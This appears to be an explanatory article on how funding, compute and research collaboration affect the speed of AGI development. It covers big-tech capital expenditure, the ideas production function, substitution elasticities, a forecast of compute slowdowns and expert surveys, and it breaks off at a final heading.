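# How Funding and Research Collaboration Affect the Speed of AGI Development

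## What is claimed about money, cooperation and the speed of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build it. They are frontier developers, a small group of organizations that train AI models among the most capable of their time. Many people claim that more investment and closer cooperation among researchers would bring AGI sooner. Others respond that rushing leads developers to skip safety and ethical safeguards.

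Timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or a stated milestone before it will arrive, have shortened. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away. By January 2025 he said three to five years, and in June 2026 he said "only a few years out". *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports these statements. It says the heads of the AI companies are too optimistic but puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. 80,000 Hours defines it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is a higher bar than matching a skilled person.

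### The case for speed and the reply to it

As a set of premises, the case that money and cooperation hasten AGI is short:

1. Progress towards AGI depends on research inputs, chiefly the work of researchers and compute (the amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP).
2. More money buys more of these inputs, and closer cooperation either adds to them or gets more out of them.
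3. So more money, or closer cooperation, brings AGI sooner.

An 80,000 Hours article comes close to claiming that funding affects the speed of AGI development. It attributes AI progress to more compute and to better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same compute. "Increasing AI performance requires exponential growth in investment and the research workforce," the article says. Its author thinks this growth will probably hit limits around 2030, and so expects either AGI by about then or a marked slowdown. If the date depends that closely on the growth of inputs, a change in funding should also move it. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the case for cooperation in *The New York Times* in July 2017. He argued that AI research was stuck and that an international project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might get it moving.

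The reply has the same shape:

1. Safeguards take time. (A safeguard is any step that protects people from harm by an AI system: testing, security, consent for data, a rule that delays release.)
2. Developers in a hurry cut what takes time.
3. So speed raises the risk of harm.

OpenAI held this view early on. In its April 2018 charter, it wrote that it feared a competitive race late in AGI development, without time for adequate precautions. It has since become one of the leading competitors. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, signed it.

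Both arguments can be right, since people who make the second mostly accept that money brings AGI sooner and object to the consequences. But the first uses "speed" to mean how soon AGI arrives, while the second uses it to mean how rushed the developers are, usually because a rival might get there first. A well-funded developer with no close rival could reach AGI early and still spend a year on testing, while two poorly funded, closely matched developers could rush all their work and still finish late.

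Each argument also has steps that could fail. Money can buy inputs only if someone is selling them, and cooperation takes up hours that researchers could have spent on their own problems. AGI might also depend on a discovery that extra money would do little to speed up. 80,000 Hours takes seriously one version of this, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and coding but stays poor at long, ill-defined tasks, because developers cannot quickly check the answers and so cannot easily train a model on them. On the other side, a developer who drops a safeguard raises the risk only if the safeguard would have worked. The claim that hurried developers cut safeguards before features or marketing is about how people behave and needs its own evidence.

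### Joint work, openness and pooled projects

"Collaboration" can mean joint work, openness or a pooled project. In joint work, co-authors or two laboratories carry out a study together. Openness means making papers, code, data or models available to outsiders, with or without joint work. One form is releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a pooled project, several institutions put money, staff and equipment into a single effort, as European governments did with CERN.

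Any of these can occur without the others. The staff of a frontier developer work together every day in private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of the results of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems step by step, although the two companies had no joint project. DeepSeek then described how simple a version of the training method could work, which gave everyone else a lead they could follow.

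Co-authorship, openness and pooled projects could also speed up AGI development in different ways. Co-authors combine skills. Openness saves outsiders from repeating work, but some of those outsiders are rivals, so it also bears on the worry about haste. A pooled project can afford larger experiments than its members could alone, though it may also end the competition that had been driving them. Evidence that co-authored papers do well is therefore poor evidence about a CERN for AI, and a finding about open-weight models doesn't settle whether co-authorship or a pooled project speeds up development.

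### A head start or a faster pace

More money could bring AGI forward once, by a fixed amount, or it could raise the rate of progress from then on. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute used to train AI models grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows about twelvefold a year.

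This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that capability depends only on effective compute. A developer that doubles its training compute once, then returns to its old growth rate, gains ln 2 / ln 12 of a year, or a little over three months, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. If the developer instead increases its compute fivefold every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress is ln 15 / ln 12, or about 1.09, times as fast. A milestone ten years away then arrives some ten months sooner. A milestone three years away arrives only three months sooner, which is no better than the single doubling achieves and far more expensive. People with short timelines should therefore care more about one large push, and less about the long-run rate of progress, than people with long timelines.

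(These growth rates are themselves moving. 80,000 Hours notes that the growth of pretraining, the first and once the largest stage of training, has slowed somewhat as developers found better uses for their compute.)

Customers can already pay for early access to better capabilities, because a model gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone willing to pay 100,000 times more could get capabilities that would otherwise be two years away. This is a one-off gain for the buyer and doesn't by itself speed up research. But if AI researchers buy these better answers and train the next model on them, research could speed up somewhat.

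### What the largest companies are spending

The usual measure of money in AI is the capital expenditure of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which is what they spend on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. In 2025 the four spent $410 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

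The total has barely moved since. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own guidance, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

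The October range is 76 to 80% above the 2025 total. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) likewise gives more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely that year. Larger totals in the press often cover more companies. For example, the $828 billion in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is an upper figure for five companies.

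Only part of this is money for AGI. Meta told investors that its spending increase for 2026 would support both its Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models, and its core business of social media advertising. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to its cloud division, whose customers run ordinary software as well as AI. Researchers' salaries mostly fall outside capital expenditure. The total is better read as a generous upper limit on what the four companies spent on AI hardware than as a research budget.

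A rise in spending also does not mean an equal rise in compute. Mint reports steep increases in memory chip prices, along with shortages of fibre-optic cable and electric power, and Business Standard attributes part of Meta's higher budget to more expensive components. Even companies with money to spend may have to wait for capacity. Fitzgerald writes that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering it.

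### Why spending and capability rise together

AI capability has risen along with spending. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since, and by September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, exceeding METR's original scale. At an 80% success rate, they managed about three hours. Because capital expenditure has also risen steeply, someone comparing the two trends might conclude that the spending caused the gains.

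Money surely drives some progress, but investors also pay for progress that has already happened. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion a year, after at least tripling annually for more than four years, and that income helps to pay for the next round of training. It also argues that if capabilities stalled, revenue would stop growing, companies would find it much harder to keep raising investment, and research would slow further. Investors' reactions to the first-quarter results are consistent with this. Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans that day. Alphabet's shares rose by more than 6% as it reported rapid growth in its cloud business, while Meta had less to show and its shares fell by about as much.

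Checking whether spending or progress rose first does not show whether the spending caused the progress, because companies also spend on progress they expect. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admitted to analysts after those results that he had no very precise plan for how each AI product would develop, but he was still raising the budget. If the capability then arrives on schedule, the spending will have come first whether or not it was the cause.

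A third factor, a new research idea, can raise both spending and capability. In 2024 developers found that they could use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make models reason at length. 80,000 Hours estimates that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million worth of computing power on this stage of training its reasoning model, at a time when OpenAI and others could have spent billions on it. This cheap method raised capability and gave companies a new reason to buy chips. But it worked only on base models that had already cost a great deal to train, so the gain was partly due to earlier spending.

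All of this would make a naive comparison overstate the effect of money. Delay causes the opposite error, since a data centre that a company pays for in 2026 may not be used for training until 2027 or later, and its effect will be missing from this year's figures. Nobody can tell from the two curves alone which error is larger.

### What a counterfactual estimate needs

Judging how funding or cooperation affects the speed of AGI means estimating when AGI would have arrived had either been different. For example, a $10 billion grant to one frontier developer would be about what Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has projected for training a single model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and around 1.4% of the four companies' capital expenditure for 2026. Anyone estimating the grant's effect has to choose a milestone first, since it might hasten an AI that writes software well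 but do little to hasten one that can run a company. They also have to estimate how much of the money is additional, because the developer might have raised the same sum from investors. If chipmakers are already selling all they can produce, the grant may only move chips from one buyer to another and raise the price. And if the recipient is a year behind the leader, it could catch up without changing when AGI arrives.

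Economists express the effect of extra inputs on progress as an elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome when an input changes by one per cent. Because funding affects progress and progress also attracts funding, they try to estimate elasticities from natural experiments, outside events that change funding for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to how well the research is going. 80,000 Hours says that an economic crisis or a conflict over Taiwan could cut investment and delay larger training runs by several years. These are roughly the right kind of event, but they would affect every frontier developer at once and leave no untouched group for comparison. Researchers therefore have to borrow elasticities from other sciences and earlier periods, or build a model and argue over its assumptions.

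Studies of cooperation and haste have the same problem. Able researchers seek each other out, so their papers would probably have been better than average even if each had worked alone. The developers under the most time pressure tend to be those with the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong, so a run of accidents among these developers could come from haste, capability, or both.

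## How does money turn into AI progress?

Most of a frontier developer's money goes on compute and staff. Developers rarely publish the split, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has pieced it together for three companies. It used press reports for Anthropic, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai it used the accounts they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. In cents per dollar of expenses, the figures come to roughly this:

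| Use | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development (R&D) | 42 | 45 | 59 |
| Compute for serving customers | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Staff | 30 (with other costs) | 15 | 23 |
| Other | – | 27 | 15 |

Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in all, and MiniMax and Z.ai a little over $300 million each.

Only a small part of the R&D compute goes into the models that the companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments at various scales, models that never came out, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. At Z.ai, then, about 7 cents of each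 dollar trained the models that customers saw. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher.)

Spending on data is hard to measure. The cost of generating synthetic data is counted as compute, and any data that MiniMax or Z.ai bought is presumably included in their "other" expenses.

Anthropic's compute bill has since grown. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

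### What money can buy quickly

The more compute a developer wants, the longer it has to wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion order usually requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years, though the frontier developer xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the developer may also need a power plant, and the wait is two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds around a year to the wait, though it says the true figure could be much smaller.

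A shortage of sites that already have a large power connection and permits is currently a bigger obstacle than finance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors committed to Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs some at short notice.

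One developer can still grow faster than the world's supply by taking chips from other users. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both rates held, OpenAI would use every AI chip in the world within four or five years. Until then, the effect of new investment depends partly on who loses the chips it buys. Moving them from an advertising system to a research laboratory could speed up AI development, but moving them from Anthropic to OpenAI may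 not.

The same goes for researchers. A company can hire a rival's researcher within months by offering better pay, but this adds nobody to the field. New specialists take years to train, so when funding grows faster than the number of researchers, some of the money only raises salaries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Its compute has grown much faster, so compute per employee has risen steeply.

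Developers can generate synthetic data as fast as their compute allows, but high-quality data from other sources could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this data as a possible bottleneck. It also cites an argument that it won't be one, because most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have.

### The ideas production function

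Economists describe how research spending leads to new ideas with an equation, the ideas production function. Charles Jones published the standard form in 1995, in a paper on economic growth. Earlier growth models implied that more researchers would make an economy grow permanently faster. Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen for decades without any such acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues apply his equation to AI:

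dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms, measured as the number by which they multiply raw compute. If A doubles, a developer needs half the compute to train an equally capable model. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment, and ∝ means "is proportional to".
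- E is the research input. Jones counted researchers, while Whitfill and colleagues count experimental compute.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to E.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

If a developer doubles its experimental compute, improvements arrive twice as fast when λ is 1, but only about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as fast when λ is 0.5, because some of the effort is duplicated. Teams working at the same time will often try the same promising idea. A developer that runs a hundred experiments at once also wastes some that it would have skipped if it had run them one at a time and learned from the earlier results.

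The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A. The left-hand side is then the proportional growth rate of the algorithms, g:

g = (dA/dt)/A ∝ E^λ / A^β

When β is positive, the same research budget buys a smaller percentage improvement each time algorithms get better, because A is in the denominator. Economists call this diminishing returns, or ideas getting harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, for example, a developer whose algorithms have doubled in quality needs twice the experimental compute to keep improving them at the old rate. If β were zero, A would drop out of the right-hand side, and a fixed budget would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year.

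Now let E grow at a steady rate, g_E. Taking logarithms of the equation for g and differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg/dt)/g = λ g_E − β g

When g is low, the right-hand side is positive and g rises. When g is high, the right-hand side is negative and g falls. It settles where λ g_E equals β g, which means that

g = (λ/β) g_E

In the long run, then, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of research inputs, regardless of the size of the budget. If one developer has ten times the budget of another and both budgets grow at the same rate, the richer developer will have better algorithms but will improve them no faster. Whitfill and colleagues think the gap between g and its long-run value halves within months, because compute is growing so quickly.

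### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years only because the industry kept adding researchers. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the 2017 version of the paper found that semiconductor research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in the other industries, products and firms they studied.

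Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on this work, objects to the word "harder". Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling was therefore a far larger step than the first, and it would be odd if it took no more people. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't affect timelines. In Jones's equation, a percentage gain in A brings a milestone forward, and percentage gains came to require more people.

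For chips, λ/β is about 5, because density grew about five times as fast as research effort in logarithmic terms. Estimates for AI are lower. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95 for OpenAI, taken from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on limited data. The comparison between chips and AI is loose, because the ratio depends on how one measures progress. A ratio near 1 would mean that a developer must increase its research inputs about tenfold to make its algorithms ten times as good.

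### What a doubling of compute buys

Suppose a developer's R&D compute, for training and experiments combined, grows fivefold a year, and progress is proportional to this growth. An investor then doubles the developer's compute, so that at every later date it has twice what it would otherwise have had.

Without the investor's money, the developer's compute would still have doubled in ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. With the money, the developer reaches every later level of compute, and so every milestone, about 5 months early, but the speed of progress does not double.

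Doubling the speed would cost far more. Compute would have to grow 25-fold a year, so the developer would need five times its planned compute after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three.

The estimate of a little over three months from 80,000 Hours' growth rates assumed that only training compute doubled and that this didn't affect algorithmic progress. Here the extra compute is also used for experiments, which improve the algorithms. The final gain doesn't depend on λ/β. Doubling E eventually makes A 2^(λ/β) times as high, and with twice the training compute, effective compute ends up 2^(1+λ/β) times as high. But effective compute was already growing 5^(1+λ/β)-fold a year, so the gain in time is ln 2 / ln 5 years, or a little over five months. λ/β only affects how much of the gain comes early. When it is 0.95, larger training runs provide a little over two and a half months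 of the gain, and the rest comes as the extra experiments improve the algorithms.

If researchers matter as well as compute, and the investor adds no researchers, the gain is slightly smaller. It is about four and a half months with the weights Whitfill and colleagues give for researchers and compute at OpenAI.

The assumption that progress is proportional to compute growth is less certain than the arithmetic. Whitfill and colleagues derive it from Jones's equation and from the growth of OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons, both of which looked steady up to 2025. They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the compute but kept the algorithms the same. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons nearly three times as long. This relationship held fairly well over about four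 orders of magnitude, although it flattened somewhat among the largest models, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

Two families is a small sample. Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, so either compute growth sped up by a similar proportion or something besides compute is contributing. This matters for forecasts, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues, that use the same relationship to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI.

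### Can researchers and compute replace each other?

A developer that can't get chips might hire more researchers to design better experiments, and one that can't find researchers might run more experiments and think less about each. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures the percentage by which developers change their ratio of compute to researchers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and adding more of one can keep research growing while the other stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding only one eventually achieves almost nothing. If σ is zero, they are useful only in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers.

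Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main equation is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies' use of compute per employee rose more than in proportion. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

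Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need experiments close to the size of current models, and that size kept growing. The number of experiments is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, with an allowance for learning from smaller runs. On the same 27 observations, the new estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

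The estimates conflict because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose even relative to wages. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they did so because compute got cheaper, it must be easy to substitute compute for researchers. But if they spent more on it even as it got more expensive, they presumably had no good alternative.

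Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The data behind the 2.58 are somewhat better. But if that version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and it eliminated the whole effect. The estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements, though the difference from 1 is not statistically clear.

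The −0.10 estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on everything other than final training runs as on the final runs. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one were the same every year and at every company, but nobody has shown that it was. The reasoning behind the frontier version is more convincing than its number, because people who develop ever larger models do need ever larger tests. A funder who pays only for salaries, or only for chips, is taking a risk.

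Developers can now also use compute to do some of the researchers' work. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of them has recently been doubling roughly every month. If this labour can replace some experiments, each better model speeds up work on the next, and extra compute could bring milestones forward by more than the doubling example suggests. Otherwise, the supply of chips for experiments will still limit progress, even if developers run thousands of agents.

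Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

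### Ideas that scale may not buy

In Jones's equation, ideas accumulate smoothly, so a bit more input always yields a bit more progress. But AGI may depend on a few particular discoveries, and until someone makes them, larger training runs would only improve systems of the wrong kind. Gary Marcus raised an objection of this kind in 2017, when he complained that AI research was stuck.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for a more cautious view in their September 2026 paper. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code for AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. Better algorithms, they say, could improve narrow capabilities quickly while broad ones lag. They also consider that AI agents might lack the judgement to choose good research questions. Human researchers would then remain the bottleneck, and developers cannot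 quickly hire many more of them.

One reply is that money also pays for the search for missing ideas. Most R&D compute already goes to work other than final training runs, and much of that work tests which ideas are good. Suppose a missing idea turns up at random, at a rate proportional to E^λ, where E is research effort, and the expected wait at the present level of effort is ten years. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort cuts the expected wait to about seven years. That saves about three years, much more than the 5 months in the doubling example, so the need for a discovery doesn't by itself make money less useful.

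Some ideas can also work only at large scale, as was the case for the cheap training method behind reasoning models. Someone who tried the same idea on a much weaker base model might well have seen no benefit and given up on it.

This reply assumes that some of the money reaches researchers who are pursuing the right approach. If none of it does, the rate of discovery is zero at any budget. A funding boom can make this more likely by drawing researchers towards the one method that is already working.

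## How much sooner or later would AGI arrive if funding changed?

In November 2025 Whitfill and colleagues forecast how AI time horizons would grow if compute growth slowed. They used OpenAI's spending plans, so the forecast also suggests what happens when a developer's budget grows more slowly. Its milestones are software tasks of a given length, which fall short of AGI because a model that can finish a month's programming half the time may still be poor at other jobs.

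### A forecast of slower compute growth

The forecast rests on four assumptions:

1. A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve as in the ideas production function, with experimental compute as the only research input.
3. Training compute and experimental compute grow in step.
4. Time horizons and R&D compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

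The first three give this equation:

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of R&D compute, and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents the larger training runs that extra compute allows, and λ/β represents the better algorithms that come from extra experiments. If g_Y and g_C were both constant, as they were under the fourth assumption, γ must have been constant too. Time horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

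Whitfill and colleagues used their comparison of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to test whether γ is constant. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The fit was worst among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the sizes differed in how efficiently they used their compute. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute an efficiently trained model would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949. The slope, their estimate of γ, was about 0.45.

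OpenAI's record is a rough check on that slope. With λ/β at 0.95, γ(1 + λ/β) is 0.89, so time horizons should grow 89% as fast as compute. At OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, which is good agreement for a slope estimated from two other companies' models. But the uncertainty is large. When Whitfill and colleagues used the slope to estimate how fast algorithms had been improving, they got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

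The estimate of future compute comes from OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

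Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more. If compute growth halves in 2028, each later doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months instead of seven, which adds seven months per doubling. A milestone two doublings away at that point is delayed by 14 months, and one ten doublings away by almost six years. Reaching 80% reliability is harder than reaching 50%, so more of the doublings it requires fall in the slow period and the delay is longer.

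Whitfill and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. The result was more sensitive to γ. The flattening among the largest models hints that γ falls as compute grows, and when they allowed for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

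### How the forecast has aged

The fourth assumption no longer holds. Since 2024, time horizons have doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold a year, while OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Under the old relationship, time horizons would have grown only about fourfold a year. The comparison is loose because other companies built some of the best models, but it suggests that time horizons have been growing about 1.5 times as fast as compute (ln 8 / ln 4).

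One possible explanation for the difference is the training of models to reason at length, which took off in 2024. If this gave developers a better way to use compute, then γ or λ/β is now higher, and a compute slowdown would still cut progress in proportion. If the extra growth, which is about a third of the total, came from something that doesn't depend on compute, then halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by a third instead of a half.

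The faster pace has a larger effect on the dates. By September 2026, the best models had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability. A working month is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 more doublings. At four months per doubling, models reach the one-month milestone around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At 80% reliability, the best models managed about three hours, so they need just under six doublings and reach the milestone in the second half of 2028. Unless progress slows for some other reason, most of the four-year and seven-year delays disappear.

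The spending projection is also more than a year old, and the largest buyers of data centres have raised their budgets sharply since then. If OpenAI's compute also keeps growing at its old rate beyond 2028, still more milestones will arrive before the slowdown. But the same arithmetic still gives delays of years for a milestone that is many doublings away, as AGI may be.

### What researchers think half the money would have cost

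The forecast treats money as compute. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked about funding more directly in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It asked machine learning researchers to estimate how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with less of one input, such as funding. In the funding example, an average laboratory had $10 million a year instead of $20 million. Each researcher answered for three of five inputs.

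| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress | Answers | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 30% | 71 | 0.51 |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 68 | 0.74 |
| Training data | Half the effort to expand it | 40% | 71 | 0.74 |
| Computing cost | Fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 59 | – |

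The last column assumes that progress is proportional to the input raised to the power of its elasticity, ε. Halving the input therefore multiplies progress by 0.5^ε. This equals 1 − loss, so ε = −log₂(1 − loss). For example, a 40% loss gives an elasticity of about 0.74.

This formula doesn't fit the question about computing cost, because hardware would have been four times as expensive as it really was by the end of the decade, rather than twice. That fourfold gap gives an elasticity of 0.5. Halfway through the decade, the gap would have been only twofold, which gives an elasticity of 1. Algorithmic progress has no entry because it is mostly a product of the other inputs.

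The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Money pays for both researchers and datasets, so halving funding should reduce progress at least as much as halving those two. Multiplying the medians for researchers and data leaves 42% of the progress (0.7 × 0.6), a loss of 58%, but the median loss for funding was 40%. Some of the mismatch may arise because different people answered different parts. The wording could also have influenced the answers, since AI Impacts gave 20 and 50 as sample answers on researcher effort, and the medians for all five inputs lie between those numbers.

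In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked the question again of some of the 2,778 AI researchers they surveyed in autumn 2023. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. In 2016, algorithmic progress had tied for the largest effect. Respondents still thought that all five inputs had contributed substantially, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

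Individual answers varied widely, and many people gave answers that are hard to believe. Some answered 0%, which means that halving the funding would have made no difference to a decade of AI research, and others answered 100%, which means that it would have stopped all progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Another reason for caution is that answers elsewhere in the survey depended on phrasing. People gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years under one phrasing and within 34 years under another. The peer-reviewed version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, leaves the question about inputs out of its main results.

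Another survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about more resources instead of fewer. In it, 51.2% of the experts thought that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of AI progress. Nearly half expected less than a doubling, so they would have to expect quite small gains from doubling the budget.

The 2016 survey answer implies a far larger effect from funding cuts than the compute model does. The median respondent thought that half the funding would have meant 40% less progress over a decade, a loss of four years, whereas in the compute model a developer with half the compute runs only one doubling time behind. Much of the difference could come from how fast budgets were growing. If AI research budgets had doubled every four years in the decade before 2016, which is 19% a year, a field with half the money would have run four years behind. The world's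 AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, so half the compute means a lag of about seven months.

### From a few per cent more to a collapse

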